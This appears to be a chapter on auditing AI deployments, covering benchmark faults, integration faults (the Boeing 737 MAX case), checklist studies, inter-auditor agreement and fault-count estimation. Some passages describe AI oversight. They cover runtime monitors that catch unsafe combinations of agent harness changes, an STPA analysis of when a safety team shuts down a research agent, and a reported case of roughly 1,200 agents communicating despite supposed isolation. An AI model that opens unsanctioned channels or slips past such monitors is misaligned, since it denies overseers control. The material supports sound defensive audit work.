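An auditor model might also favor models from its own company, for example by flagging tasks that confuse them. Wang and colleagues used a Claude model as the auditor, but systems built on Claude didn't clearly gain more than others. On SWE-bench Verified, removing all flagged tasks raised the top Claude-based system's score by 11.6 points, compared with 11.5 for a system using ByteDance's Doubao model and 10.9 for one using Gemini 3 Pro.

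Human experts also miss faults. One BIXBench reference program silently discarded two samples, although the instruction didn't mention this step. All five models detected the problem, but the experts who revised the tasks had not marked it as a fault. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who know why a step is sensible forget that it isn't written down.

Some checks need no judgment. An auditor can run every test request for the office assistant with a substitute that does nothing, and confirm that it fails each one. The auditor can then submit a known correct answer to each request, all of which should pass. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which treats Terminal-Bench as a product that needs maintenance, makes this second check a minimum requirement and also expects the correct solution to run reliably within the benchmark's limits. The auditor can also introduce a small error into each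 correct answer, such as changing an email's recipient, and confirm that the grader rejects it.

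## Faults that arise between components

An *integration fault* is a failure caused by how components interact, and it can occur even when every component passes its own checks. Suppose the office assistant's mail server accepts any address in a contact group called "law firm", and a separate program adds the lawyers named on each new contract to that group. Both work as intended, but once a contract names the other side's lawyers, the assistant can email them confidential drafts. Two of Anthropic's faults similarly depended on combinations of conditions. The caching bug appeared only after a session had been idle, and the compiler bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

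### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than the model before it, and in some conditions they pushed the nose up. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and either of two sensors reported that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle.

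Boeing also studied what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had pilots respond in a simulator while the tail moved as MCAS would move it. It studied their response "regardless of underlying cause", so it didn't simulate a faulty sensor. A false sensor reading also makes the control column shake, as it does before a stall, and sets off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the unwanted movement. It rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

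On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The automatic system pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes while the crew dealt with other warnings, and all 189 people on board died. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same problem, switched off the electric control of the tail and landed. A similar crash in Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 157 people. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

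A sensor gave false readings, so at least one part failed. The failure in certification was that Boeing had not tested the false reading, MCAS, the warnings and the pilots together.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, then asked for a Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), with experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Boeing had followed the FAA's process for approving changes to an existing aircraft, which worked for separate changes but didn't require an analysis of every interaction across the whole aircraft. Boeing had also extended MCAS from high speeds to low ones without updating some of the safety documents. The review's chair, Christopher Hart, warned that complying with every applicable rule does not necessarily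 ensure safety, and the same applies to completing any checklist.

JATR members recommended that the FAA evaluate each change from the top down, starting with the whole aircraft. Regulators also kept the inspection of parts. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing had to explain how its top-down analysis fits with its bottom-up analysis of failures. Boeing also submitted an integrated safety assessment dated August 2020.

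### What AI audits cover

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, start from the 737 MAX and ask whether anyone audits AI systems for this kind of fault. They screened 4,259 documents, about a third of them duplicates, and kept 58 that treat the integration of a system as a central part of an audit. They found three places where such audits look:

- Between components of one system. For example, software that sends patient records to a diagnostic model might introduce formatting errors.
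- Between a system and its surroundings, such as the way physicians use the model's recommendations when deciding whom to treat first.
- Between systems, as when a language model writes summaries of patient records and a second model uses them to predict risk.

Of the documents Davis and colleagues reviewed, 65.5% propose an audit instead of applying an existing method. Only 10.3% assess whether the connections between parts are compatible, for instance by confirming that software versions match. The review also cites a 2025 study in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. Its searches ended in November 2024, so it misses most of the later work on agents.

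Davis and colleagues blame this gap partly on "component-level" evaluation, their term for judging one part of an AI system, usually the model, in isolation. The criticism is fair for evaluations that rely on a benchmark score. It applies only partly to an audit that inspects the model, prompts, permissions, logs and staff procedures in turn, because such an audit covers many parts that a model test ignores. But the audit will still miss the connections between those parts unless the checklist includes them.

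### Safe changes that are unsafe together

Some agents now revise their own harness as they work, by saving memories, rewriting prompts and adding tools. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether changes that are safe separately can be unsafe together. In its introductory example, one change adds Bob to a group of authorized people, and another lets that group use an additional bank account. Either change alone is harmless, but together they give Bob access to the account.

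For each request, the researchers ran the original harness, the harness with each change alone, and the harness with both. None of the changes came from an attacker. The researchers kept a case only if the first three versions were safe and neither change made the agent less useful. They counted the cases in which the combination broke a safety rule. They also required evidence from the run that the violation depended on both changes, which helps rule out chance violations. For three changes, they ran all eight versions and required the seven that lacked at least one change to be safe.

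| Test set | Pairs of changes kept | Unsafe together | Triples kept | Unsafe only as a triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 157 | 22 | 138 | 15 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | not tested | not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 578 | 3 |

The rate for pairs ranges from 1.5% to 18%, largely because the test sets differ in their tasks and in how likely the changes are to affect each other. The agents all ran on one fairly small model, Qwen3-32B. These figures therefore don't show how often such failures happen in working companies. On AgentDojo, 443 of the 600 pairs dropped out because the harness was already unsafe or less useful with one change or none, so checking changes separately still catches many bad changes. But testing every pair would have missed all 18 of the failures that needed three changes.

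Checking each agent separately can't guarantee that the whole system is safe. If one agent can read confidential contracts and another can email outsiders, neither can leak a contract alone, but together they can. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two sets of abilities can each be safe but become unsafe when combined, and that three abilities and one rule are enough. Spera acknowledges that the example is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades.

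A list of approved agents has a similar problem, as *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves. Suppose agent A is safe with agent D, and agent B is safe with agent C, but A and B are unsafe together. A list that permits every safe pair must include both A and B, so it also permits an unsafe pair.

These proofs rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that failures are common. Spera found that 42.6% of about 900 recorded agent runs had steps that needed several abilities at once, but most such steps are presumably harmless. It is hard for an auditor to write down all the rules for which abilities combine to produce which others, but given those rules, a simple program can quickly work out everything that a group of agents could do.

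### Testing combinations

Twelve components form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs and 12 × 11 × 10 / 6 = 220 triples. At 15 minutes each, the pairs would take 16.5 hours and the triples 55. A deployment with 60 components has 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples, and the triples would take one auditor more than four years. Many components never exchange anything, so the auditor can leave out some pairs. But it's easy to leave out too many, because two programs that never communicate can still affect each other by changing the same contact group.

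Auditors also have to repeat this work after every change. An agent with ten memories, ten prompts and ten tools has 1,300 combinations of two or three components of different types. One new memory adds another 120.

*Combination testing* reduces the work by covering many pairs in each test. Here are four things that could vary when the office assistant sends a summary, each with two possible values:

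| Test | Model | Session | Contract | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main | Idle for over an hour | Long | Staff |
| 2 | Main | Active | Short | Law firm |
| 3 | Backup | Idle for over an hour | Short | Law firm |
| 4 | Backup | Active | Long | Law firm |
| 5 | Backup | Active | Short | Staff |

Four factors with two values each form six pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of values, so a tester has 24 combinations to cover. Five well-chosen tests can cover all 24, while testing every possible setup would take 16. With twelve such factors, there are 4,096 possible setups, but seven tests can cover every combination for every pair. For four factors with three values each, ten tests can replace 81, as an example in *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) shows.

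None of the five tests combines the backup model, an idle session and a long contract, so a fault that occurs only when all three are present would go unnoticed. The tests cover 20 of the 32 possible three-way combinations.

Testers accept such gaps because most known software faults need few conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) summarize an earlier study of a web browser and a web server. One or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70% of the documented failures, and no failure needed more than six. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that estimates of the share of faults pair testing can find range from 50% to 97%. For stronger assurance, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six factors, though this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

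These figures come from ordinary software. Researchers have also applied the method to deep learning, and *TestifAI* (2026) explains that it still relies on the assumption that most failures involve only a few factors. A language model's input is free text, which a tester can't reduce to a few values without leaving out most possible inputs. The model's output can also vary from run to run. If a fault appears in 5% of runs with a given setup, the tester needs 59 runs of that setup for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

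A failed test also doesn't show which combination caused the failure. If only Test 3 fails, the cause could be an idle session combined with the backup model, with a short contract or with the law firm, since no other test includes any of those pairs. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) addresses this limitation by designing larger sets of tests.

Combination testing covers only the factors someone has listed, and people often forget to include the order of events. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, describes groups of models whose conclusions change dramatically when the models deliberate in a different order. Early judgments can also spread through a group whether or not they are correct.

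### Starting from unsafe actions

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) begins with the harm that people want to prevent. In failure mode and effects analysis, analysts ask how each component could break. In STPA, they ask how each command in the system could be unsafe, even if nothing is broken. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

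1. List the losses to prevent, such as a leak of secret data, and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including the commands they give and the information they get back.
3. For each command, ask whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time or keeps it in force for the wrong length of time.
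4. Work out how each of these unsafe commands could come about.

Mylius applies the method to a hypothetical AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company. One of the commands is the safety team's order to shut the agent down:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The team doesn't shut down the agent when secret data leaks |
| Given wrongly | The team shuts it down when there has been no leak |
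| Given too late | The team delays after an attempted leak |
| In force for too long | The agent stays off after the team has investigated and finished its repairs |

The office assistant could have the problem in the third row even if every part works. Suppose the alarm sends a message within a minute, the written procedure tells staff to cut off the assistant as soon as they read it, and the switch works. Each passes its own check, but the message goes to a mailbox that nobody reads at night, so a leak that starts at midnight continues until morning. An auditor would do better to test the whole sequence by triggering the alarm at night and measuring how long the assistant takes to lose access.

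*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also makes the general point that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop works properly. A mismatch can also develop when one component changes and another doesn't. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes the rule that safeguards must always match or exceed the capabilities of the deployed model. After a company installs a more capable model, its old safeguards might still pass all their old checks but no longer be strong enough.

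*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that STPA takes a lot of work and needs experts. But Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius's own analysis shows that STPA raises useful questions about AI deployments, but it doesn't measure whether STPA finds more real faults than other methods.

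### Checking the connections

A defender of component-by-component inspection can reply that connections also belong on the list. An auditor can give each connection its own entry, with a *contract* that states what one side must deliver and what the other assumes. For the contact group, the contract would require that the group contain only people at the company's law firm. The auditor would process a test legal agreement that names an outside lawyer, then try to email that lawyer using the assistant's credential. This check would find the fault described at the start of this section.

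Contracts help to find real bugs. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied ten popular open-source agents and found that the developers' tests ran, on average, only 44% of the lines in the harness code that depends on a model's output. They then built HarnessTester, which has a language model write tests that respect the contracts between parts of the harness. These tests missed most of a set of 250 past bugs but caught 43, compared with 2 for the best general-purpose tool. They also found 122 bugs in the agents' latest versions, 88 of which were previously unknown.

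Some contracts are much easier to test than others. Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 decision points that depend on a model's output. The developers' tests fully covered 38% of those that handle tool calls but only 14% of those that coordinate an agent's work, and 63% of the coordination points had no coverage. According to the researchers, this is because tool calls usually have a fixed format, whereas coordination depends on everything earlier in the run. Good support for testing helps. The developers of Kimi Code, one of the agents, had built reusable tools for setting up realistic situations, and their tests ran 93% of the relevant lines.

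When there are too many combinations to test in advance, a monitor can check them as they occur. Zhang and colleagues built one that maps changes that might interact and checks an agent's action before it acts on a mapped combination. On AgentDojo, the monitor reduced the unsafe pairs from 22 to 2 while checking only a third of the agent's actions. Checking every action left 1 but added 104 seconds per task, compared with 33 for the monitor. Retesting the whole harness after each change left 6. Even whole-system tests can miss integration faults, because they reveal only the interactions that happen during the test.

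A contract between components can't cover a connection that nobody knows about. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another although they were supposed to be isolated. An auditor can search network records for unknown connections or try to create one, but finding none is weak evidence that none exist.

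Contracts also work poorly when components exchange ordinary language. The auditor can require the contract agent to send the mail agent a summary of under 500 words with no account numbers, and a program can check both conditions. But the mail agent may still misunderstand a sentence in that summary, depending on the wording, the model and the rest of the conversation, and the auditor has no complete list of cases to test.

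*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* points out that agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety measures. This makes it harder to use a monitor that reads every agent's context, which would simplify the problem. If a company's law firm uses an AI agent to read its email, the company's auditor can send the agent test messages with the firm's permission, but usually can't inspect its prompts or tools, or see who it forwards contracts to.

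## Measuring whether the audit finds faults

An auditor can complete every check on a list, including checks on the connections between components, and still miss most of the faults in a deployment. Evaluating an audit requires measuring whether the checklist improves on unaided inspection, whether different auditors reach the same verdicts, and how many faults remain afterward. These need separate measurements because a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. Two auditors can reach the same verdict because both overlooked the office assistant's open mail credential. A checklist that raises the *detection rate* (the share of the faults present that an audit finds) from 30% to 45% is an improvement, but it still leaves more than half of the faults undetected.

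### Code review with and without a checklist

The closest experiments come from software engineering, where researchers plant known faults in a program and count how many each inspector finds. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people, most of them working software engineers, review 160 lines of Java code that registered website users and contained two security flaws. When a database request failed, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

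One group of reviewers got no special instructions, and a second was asked to look for security problems. The third and fourth groups got the same request as the second, plus a checklist. The third group's checklist had 22 items and was based on one from OWASP, while the fourth group's had only the seven items relevant to this code. Both checklists included items that pointed to the two flaws.

| Group | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
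|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Asked to focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, with seven-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

In a study by Braz and colleagues, reviewers given no instructions found 8 flaws and missed 58, a detection rate of 12%. The three groups asked to focus on security together found 127 and missed 107, a rate of 54%, or about four and a half times as high. Braz and colleagues report that reviewers asked to focus on security were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but this figure compares odds, meaning flaws found divided by flaws missed. The odds were 0.14 without instructions and 1.19 in the other three groups, which is between eight and nine times as high.

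Neither checklist added a statistically significant improvement to the simple request, but the groups were too small to rule out a useful one. With about 41 reviewers in each group, the study had an 80% chance of finding a benefit only if the checklist raised detection by at least 26 to 29 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a gain of 10 points.

In the two groups without a checklist, the most common reason reviewers gave for missing MD5 was a lack of knowledge or experience. This suggests why a checklist might not help, since a question about weak encryption is little use to a reviewer who doesn't know that MD5 is weak.

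Les Hatton (2008), in *Testing the Value of Checklists in Code Inspections*, analyzed 308 inspections by professional engineers and also found no significant benefit from checklists. On average, one engineer found about 53% of the faults. Engineers differed by a factor of ten in how many faults they found per hour, and differences that large can easily hide a modest effect of checklists.

In a smaller experiment, the checklist group did worse. Akinola and Osofisan (2009), in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, gave 20 computer science students a 156-line program with 18 planted errors. The students worked separately at networked computers, and half of them had a checklist on the screen. Akinola and Osofisan concluded that the two methods are equally good, because the difference in detection was not significant (p = 0.267).

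That test compared only four averages from each group, for imaginary teams of one, two, three and four students. The paper also lists each student's result. Students without the checklist found 46% of the errors on average, and those with it found 33%. A standard t-test on these 20 results gives a p-value of about 0.005, so the checklist group's lower score is unlikely to be due to chance, and the results don't show that the methods are equal. They may not apply to professionals, because the students were inspecting code for the first time and all read the same small program.

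Other experiments have had mixed results. Braz and colleagues cite one in which students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms. They also cite two on requirements documents in which checklists made no significant difference.

### Giving each inspector a different job

A checklist often tells inspectors what to look for but not how to find it. In *perspective-based reading*, each inspector instead takes the role of someone who has to use the code, and produces something while reading it. For example, a tester writes test cases, and a code analyst describes what each function does.

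Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, compared perspective-based reading with checklists in three runs, with 60 developers in total at Bosch Telecom. Each developer inspected one piece of software with a checklist and another with perspective-based reading, and the order varied between groups. The software's author or an experienced colleague had planted typical faults that automatic tools wouldn't catch. The researchers then combined the findings of pairs of developers.

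Pairs found between 58% and 78% of the faults on average, depending on the run and the method. Pairs using perspective-based reading found more faults in all three runs, by about 13, 9 and 15 percentage points, though the 9-point difference could be due to chance. They also spent less time per fault.

The comparison is limited because the researchers couldn't assign developers to groups at random and no group worked without an aid. In the perspective-based pairs, one developer was the tester and the other the code analyst, while both members of a checklist pair had the same list. Some of the gain may therefore come from dividing the work. Perspective-based reading also doesn't always find more faults. Akinola and Osofisan cite a 2002 study of design diagrams in which reviewers using checklists found 70% of the faults and those using perspective-based reading found 69%.

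Laitenberger and colleagues describe four weaknesses of ordinary checklists. The checklists usually cover only types of fault that somebody has already seen. They contain too many questions and give little guidance on how to answer them. They don't require inspectors to record how they reached an answer, so nobody can repeat the analysis, and they make every inspector check everything.

The rewritten oversight check for the office assistant avoids some of these problems. The auditor sends three trial messages and compares the results with the log, which leaves evidence that someone else can examine. The check is more like a perspective-based task than a yes-or-no question, so the poor results for checklists may not apply to it, but these experiments don't show that it works.

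### Surgical checklists

The best-known success of a checklist is in surgery. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) tested the World Health Organization's 19-item list in eight hospitals in eight cities, including Toronto, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. The Hospitalist's *Reliance on Checklist Cuts Surgical Deaths* reports that the study included more than 7,600 patients. After the hospitals introduced the list, the complication rate fell from 11% to 7% and the in-hospital death rate from 1.5% to 0.8%.

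Hospitals in Ontario, Canada, then adopted surgical checklists under a province-wide policy. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before each hospital adopted a list with the three months after. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* gives the sample sizes as 109,341 before and 106,360 after, from 101 hospitals. Complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. If deaths had fallen as steeply as in the 2009 study, Ontario would have had about 290 fewer in the second period than it did.

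There are several possible reasons for the difference:

- Ontario's hospitals may not have used the lists properly. They reported very high compliance themselves, and Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted those reports in an editorial quoted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.
- Ontario's rates were much lower to begin with, which left less room for improvement.
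- The 2009 study had no comparison hospitals that carried on without the list, so other changes during the same months may have helped. Patient Safety Solutions notes a debate about whether the list itself or a change in hospital culture was responsible. Outcomes improved even though teams didn't complete every item.
- Three months may be too short for a hospital to change its habits.

Later studies haven't settled the question. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, reached the conclusion in its title.

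Surgical checklists and code inspection checklists also have different purposes. A surgical team already knows how to do each step and needs a reminder, whereas a code inspector has to recognize a fault that nobody has pointed out. An AI deployment audit includes both kinds of work. A checklist item about canceling a former employee's access is a reminder, and the main risk is that someone ticks the box without looking. Noticing that a program adds opposing lawyers to a trusted contact group is more like finding a fault in code. A checklist might help a lot with the first task and very little with the second.

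### Whether auditors agree

Suppose two auditors separately examine the same deployment using the same 100 checks, with these results:

| | Auditor B: fail | Auditor B: pass |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor A: fail | 5 | 5 |
| Auditor A: pass | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 checks. But each of them passes 90% of the checks, so they would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. Both would pass a check with probability 0.9 × 0.9, and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1, which makes 0.82 in total. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this chance level, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

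kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The 0.44 here is low because the auditors agreed mostly on checks they both marked as passed. Of the 15 checks that at least one auditor marked as failed, both marked only five as failed.

Kappa depends on how common failures are. If each auditor had marked half of the checks as failed and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. An audit report should therefore include the whole table as well as kappa. The kappa of 0.44 is also uncertain, because with 100 checks its 95% range runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8.

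The ten disagreements are more useful for improving the checklist than the kappa. If the auditors looked at the same evidence and reached different verdicts, the condition probably needs clearer wording. If they looked at different evidence, the check should specify which evidence to use. Disagreement on a mandatory check needs attention even if kappa is high, because one dispute about the mail credential matters more than several about outdated documents.

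Agreement between two auditors doesn't show that they are right, because both can reach the same wrong verdict, for example by reading a settings file that the mail server no longer loads.

#### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test each tool for bias every year, and the employer must notify candidates and publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement.

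The department reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these potential problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, data and methods, and public posting.

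The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for this work and could have consulted the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that it didn't use the workbook or consult the office. The gap therefore shows that a department can have a checklist without using it, not that two people using the same checklist will disagree.

Nobody has established which review was right. The 17 cases are potential violations, and the Comptroller may have read the law more strictly than the department did. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all the potential violations.

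Comparing two audits requires both verdicts on each item, so the two totals aren't enough to calculate kappa. If the 17 problems were at 17 different companies, including the one the department had identified, the reviews would agree on 16 of the 32 companies and kappa would be about 0.06. If all 17 problems were at the one company the department had identified, the reviews would agree on every company and kappa would be 1.

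The Comptroller's staff also tested how the city handled complaints. They called 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. This result is easier to interpret than the disagreement about the 32 companies, because the callers knew where each call should have gone.

### Estimating how many faults remain

Even when auditors agree and the checklist helps, a company will want to know what the audit missed. It can estimate this in three simple ways, each of which relies on assumptions that may not hold.

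#### Adding a second inspector

Suppose one inspector finds 53% of the faults, as in Hatton's study, and another with the same detection rate works separately. The chance that both miss a given fault is 0.47 × 0.47, or 0.22, so together they should find 78%. Hatton's two-person teams found 76%.

The calculation assumes that all faults are equally hard to find and that one inspector's misses are unrelated to the other's. Suppose instead that half the faults are easy and half are hard, and that each inspector finds 90% of the easy ones and 16% of the hard ones. One inspector still finds 53% overall, but two together find 99% of the easy faults and 29% of the hard ones, or 64% overall. Three find only 70%, compared with 90% if all faults were equally hard.

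Two auditors with the same checklist are especially likely to miss the same faults, because neither has a reason to look at anything the list leaves out.

#### Counting the overlap

In *capture-recapture*, the method used earlier to estimate missing components, the overlap between two inspectors' findings gives an estimate of the total. Suppose one auditor finds 12 faults and another finds 10, and six of these are the same. The second auditor found half of the first auditor's 12, so the second auditor's own 10 should be about half of the total:

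estimated total = (first auditor's count × second auditor's count) / number shared = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about four remain.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the number of shared findings. If there had been four instead of six, it would be 30 faults. With six, a standard uncertainty calculation gives an upper limit of about 25 faults, so as many as nine could remain even if all the assumptions hold.

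The method assumes that:

- the auditors work independently, and nobody adds or repairs faults between their inspections;
- every fault is equally easy to find, at least for one of the auditors;
- every finding is a real fault;
- someone can tell when two differently worded findings describe the same fault.

If some faults are easier for both auditors to find, the auditors will share too many findings and the estimate will be too low. If there are ten more faults that neither auditor has the skill to recognize, the estimate will still be 20. False alarms can make the estimate too high. If two of the first auditor's unshared findings were wrong, the correct estimate would be 10 × 10 / 6, or about 17.

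Dividing the work also makes the estimate too high. If one auditor concentrates on permissions and the other on logs, they will share few findings even if each is thorough. The perspective-based pairs at Bosch would have had this problem. The company has to choose between having auditors look for different things, which may find more faults, and having them look for the same things, which gives a better estimate of what they missed.

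#### Planting faults

A *seeded fault* is a defect that someone plants to see whether an audit finds it. If an audit finds 15 of 20 seeded faults, or 75%, and also finds 30 real ones, the best estimate is 30 / 0.75 = 40 real faults, ten of which the auditors missed.

An audit that finds all 20 seeded faults could still have a miss rate of nearly 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An audit that misses 14% of faults has a 0.86²⁰, or about 5%, chance of finding all 20. If the audit finds 19 of the 20, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 22%.

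| Seeded faults, all found | Highest miss rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row applies to Anthropic's re-test of its code reviewer on one known bug. The table applies separately to each kind of fault. If ten of the 20 seeded faults concern permissions and ten concern logs, finding all 20 still allows a miss rate of up to 26% for each kind.

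All of these figures rest on the assumptions that the seeded faults are as hard to find as the real ones and that the auditor's chance of finding one fault doesn't depend on whether they find the others. The first assumption is harder to defend. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, reviewers without special instructions found MD5 seven times as often as the password in the log, though both flaws were in the same short program. A company that planted only flaws like MD5 would overestimate the share of real faults its reviewers find.

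BenchGuard and Auto Benchmark Audit compared their tools' findings with faults that people had found separately, instead of using artificial faults. This comparison leaves out any faults that both the tools and those people missed.

### Testing an audit of an AI deployment

Most AI audit frameworks have not been through such tests. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) recommend planting faults in realistic workflows to see whether the people and software around a model detect, contain and recover from them. They also suggest measuring how many planted errors human reviewers catch, since a reviewer may lack the time or authority to disagree with the system. But they describe their measures as illustrative rather than universally validated, and ask future researchers to test whether the framework improves detection in practice.

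Zhao's method for auditing claims about agents and Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits are still untried in practice. Shah and Kathrotia tested their transfer records on planted faults, but only of the kinds the records cover.

A fair test of a checklist audit could use copies of the office assistant with a dummy mail server, so that a planted fault can't leak a real contract. People outside the audit team would plant the faults. They shouldn't see the checklist, or they may plant only what it covers. They should include faults in single components and faults between components:

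| Kind of fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Permission | The mail credential accepts any recipient |
| Model version | The server runs a compressed copy of the approved model |
| Log | The harness fails to record one tool call in 50 |
| Grader | The test system passes an empty reply |
| Integration | A program adds every lawyer named in a contract to the trusted contact group |
| Staff procedure | The night alarm goes to a mailbox that nobody reads |

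Before the audit, the people who plant the faults should confirm that each one causes the intended failure. Some copies should have no planted faults, to measure false alarms.

The organizers would then randomly assign auditors to two groups with the same number of hours. One group would get the checklist, and the other only a written request to look for faults in permissions, logs, tests and the connections between components. Without that request, the comparison would include the effect of telling people where to look, which was very large in Braz and colleagues' experiment. The organizers should also run the company's 500 test requests on every copy to show which faults inspection finds that the average score doesn't reveal.

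Using separate groups of auditors for the two methods is safer here, because an auditor who has used the checklist will remember it when working without it. The drawback is that auditors differ a lot in speed, which would matter less if each one tried both methods, as the developers at Bosch did.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the detection rate from 50% to 70%, the organizers need about 90 attempts per group, where an attempt is one auditor looking for one fault. This comes from the formula in the section on serving faults, 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.2². Nine auditors with ten faults each would be enough if every attempt were independent, but a skilled auditor will tend to do well on all ten. If the correlation between any two of an auditor's results is 0.1, the organizers need 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, times as many attempts, which means about 18 auditors per group.

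Few companies could pay 36 auditors to inspect copies of one assistant, but a standards body or several auditing firms could share the cost. For each group, the organizers should report the detection rate for every kind of fault, the number of false alarms, the hours spent and whether the auditors correctly approved or blocked each copy. If two auditors inspected each copy separately, the organizers could also calculate kappa and check whether capture-recapture gives a sensible estimate, because they would know how many faults they had planted.

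Auditors will probably find some real faults that nobody planted. Laitenberger and colleagues added each such fault, once confirmed, to the list of known ones and then checked all the other reports for it. The organizers should do the same, so that they don't count a real fault as a false alarm.

A single company can run a smaller version by planting 20 new faults in a copy before each yearly audit. If auditors find all 60 over three years, the company can estimate that the miss rate for faults of that kind is below 5%, provided the audit hasn't changed much. The auditors should know that the company sometimes plants faults, but not when, because people who expect a test may look harder than usual.

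After every real incident, the company should also find out whether the fault already existed at the last audit. If it did and no check covered it, the checklist needs a new entry. If a check covered it but the auditor marked that check as passed, someone should repeat the check with the original evidence to find out whether the mistake came from the check's wording, the evidence or the auditor.
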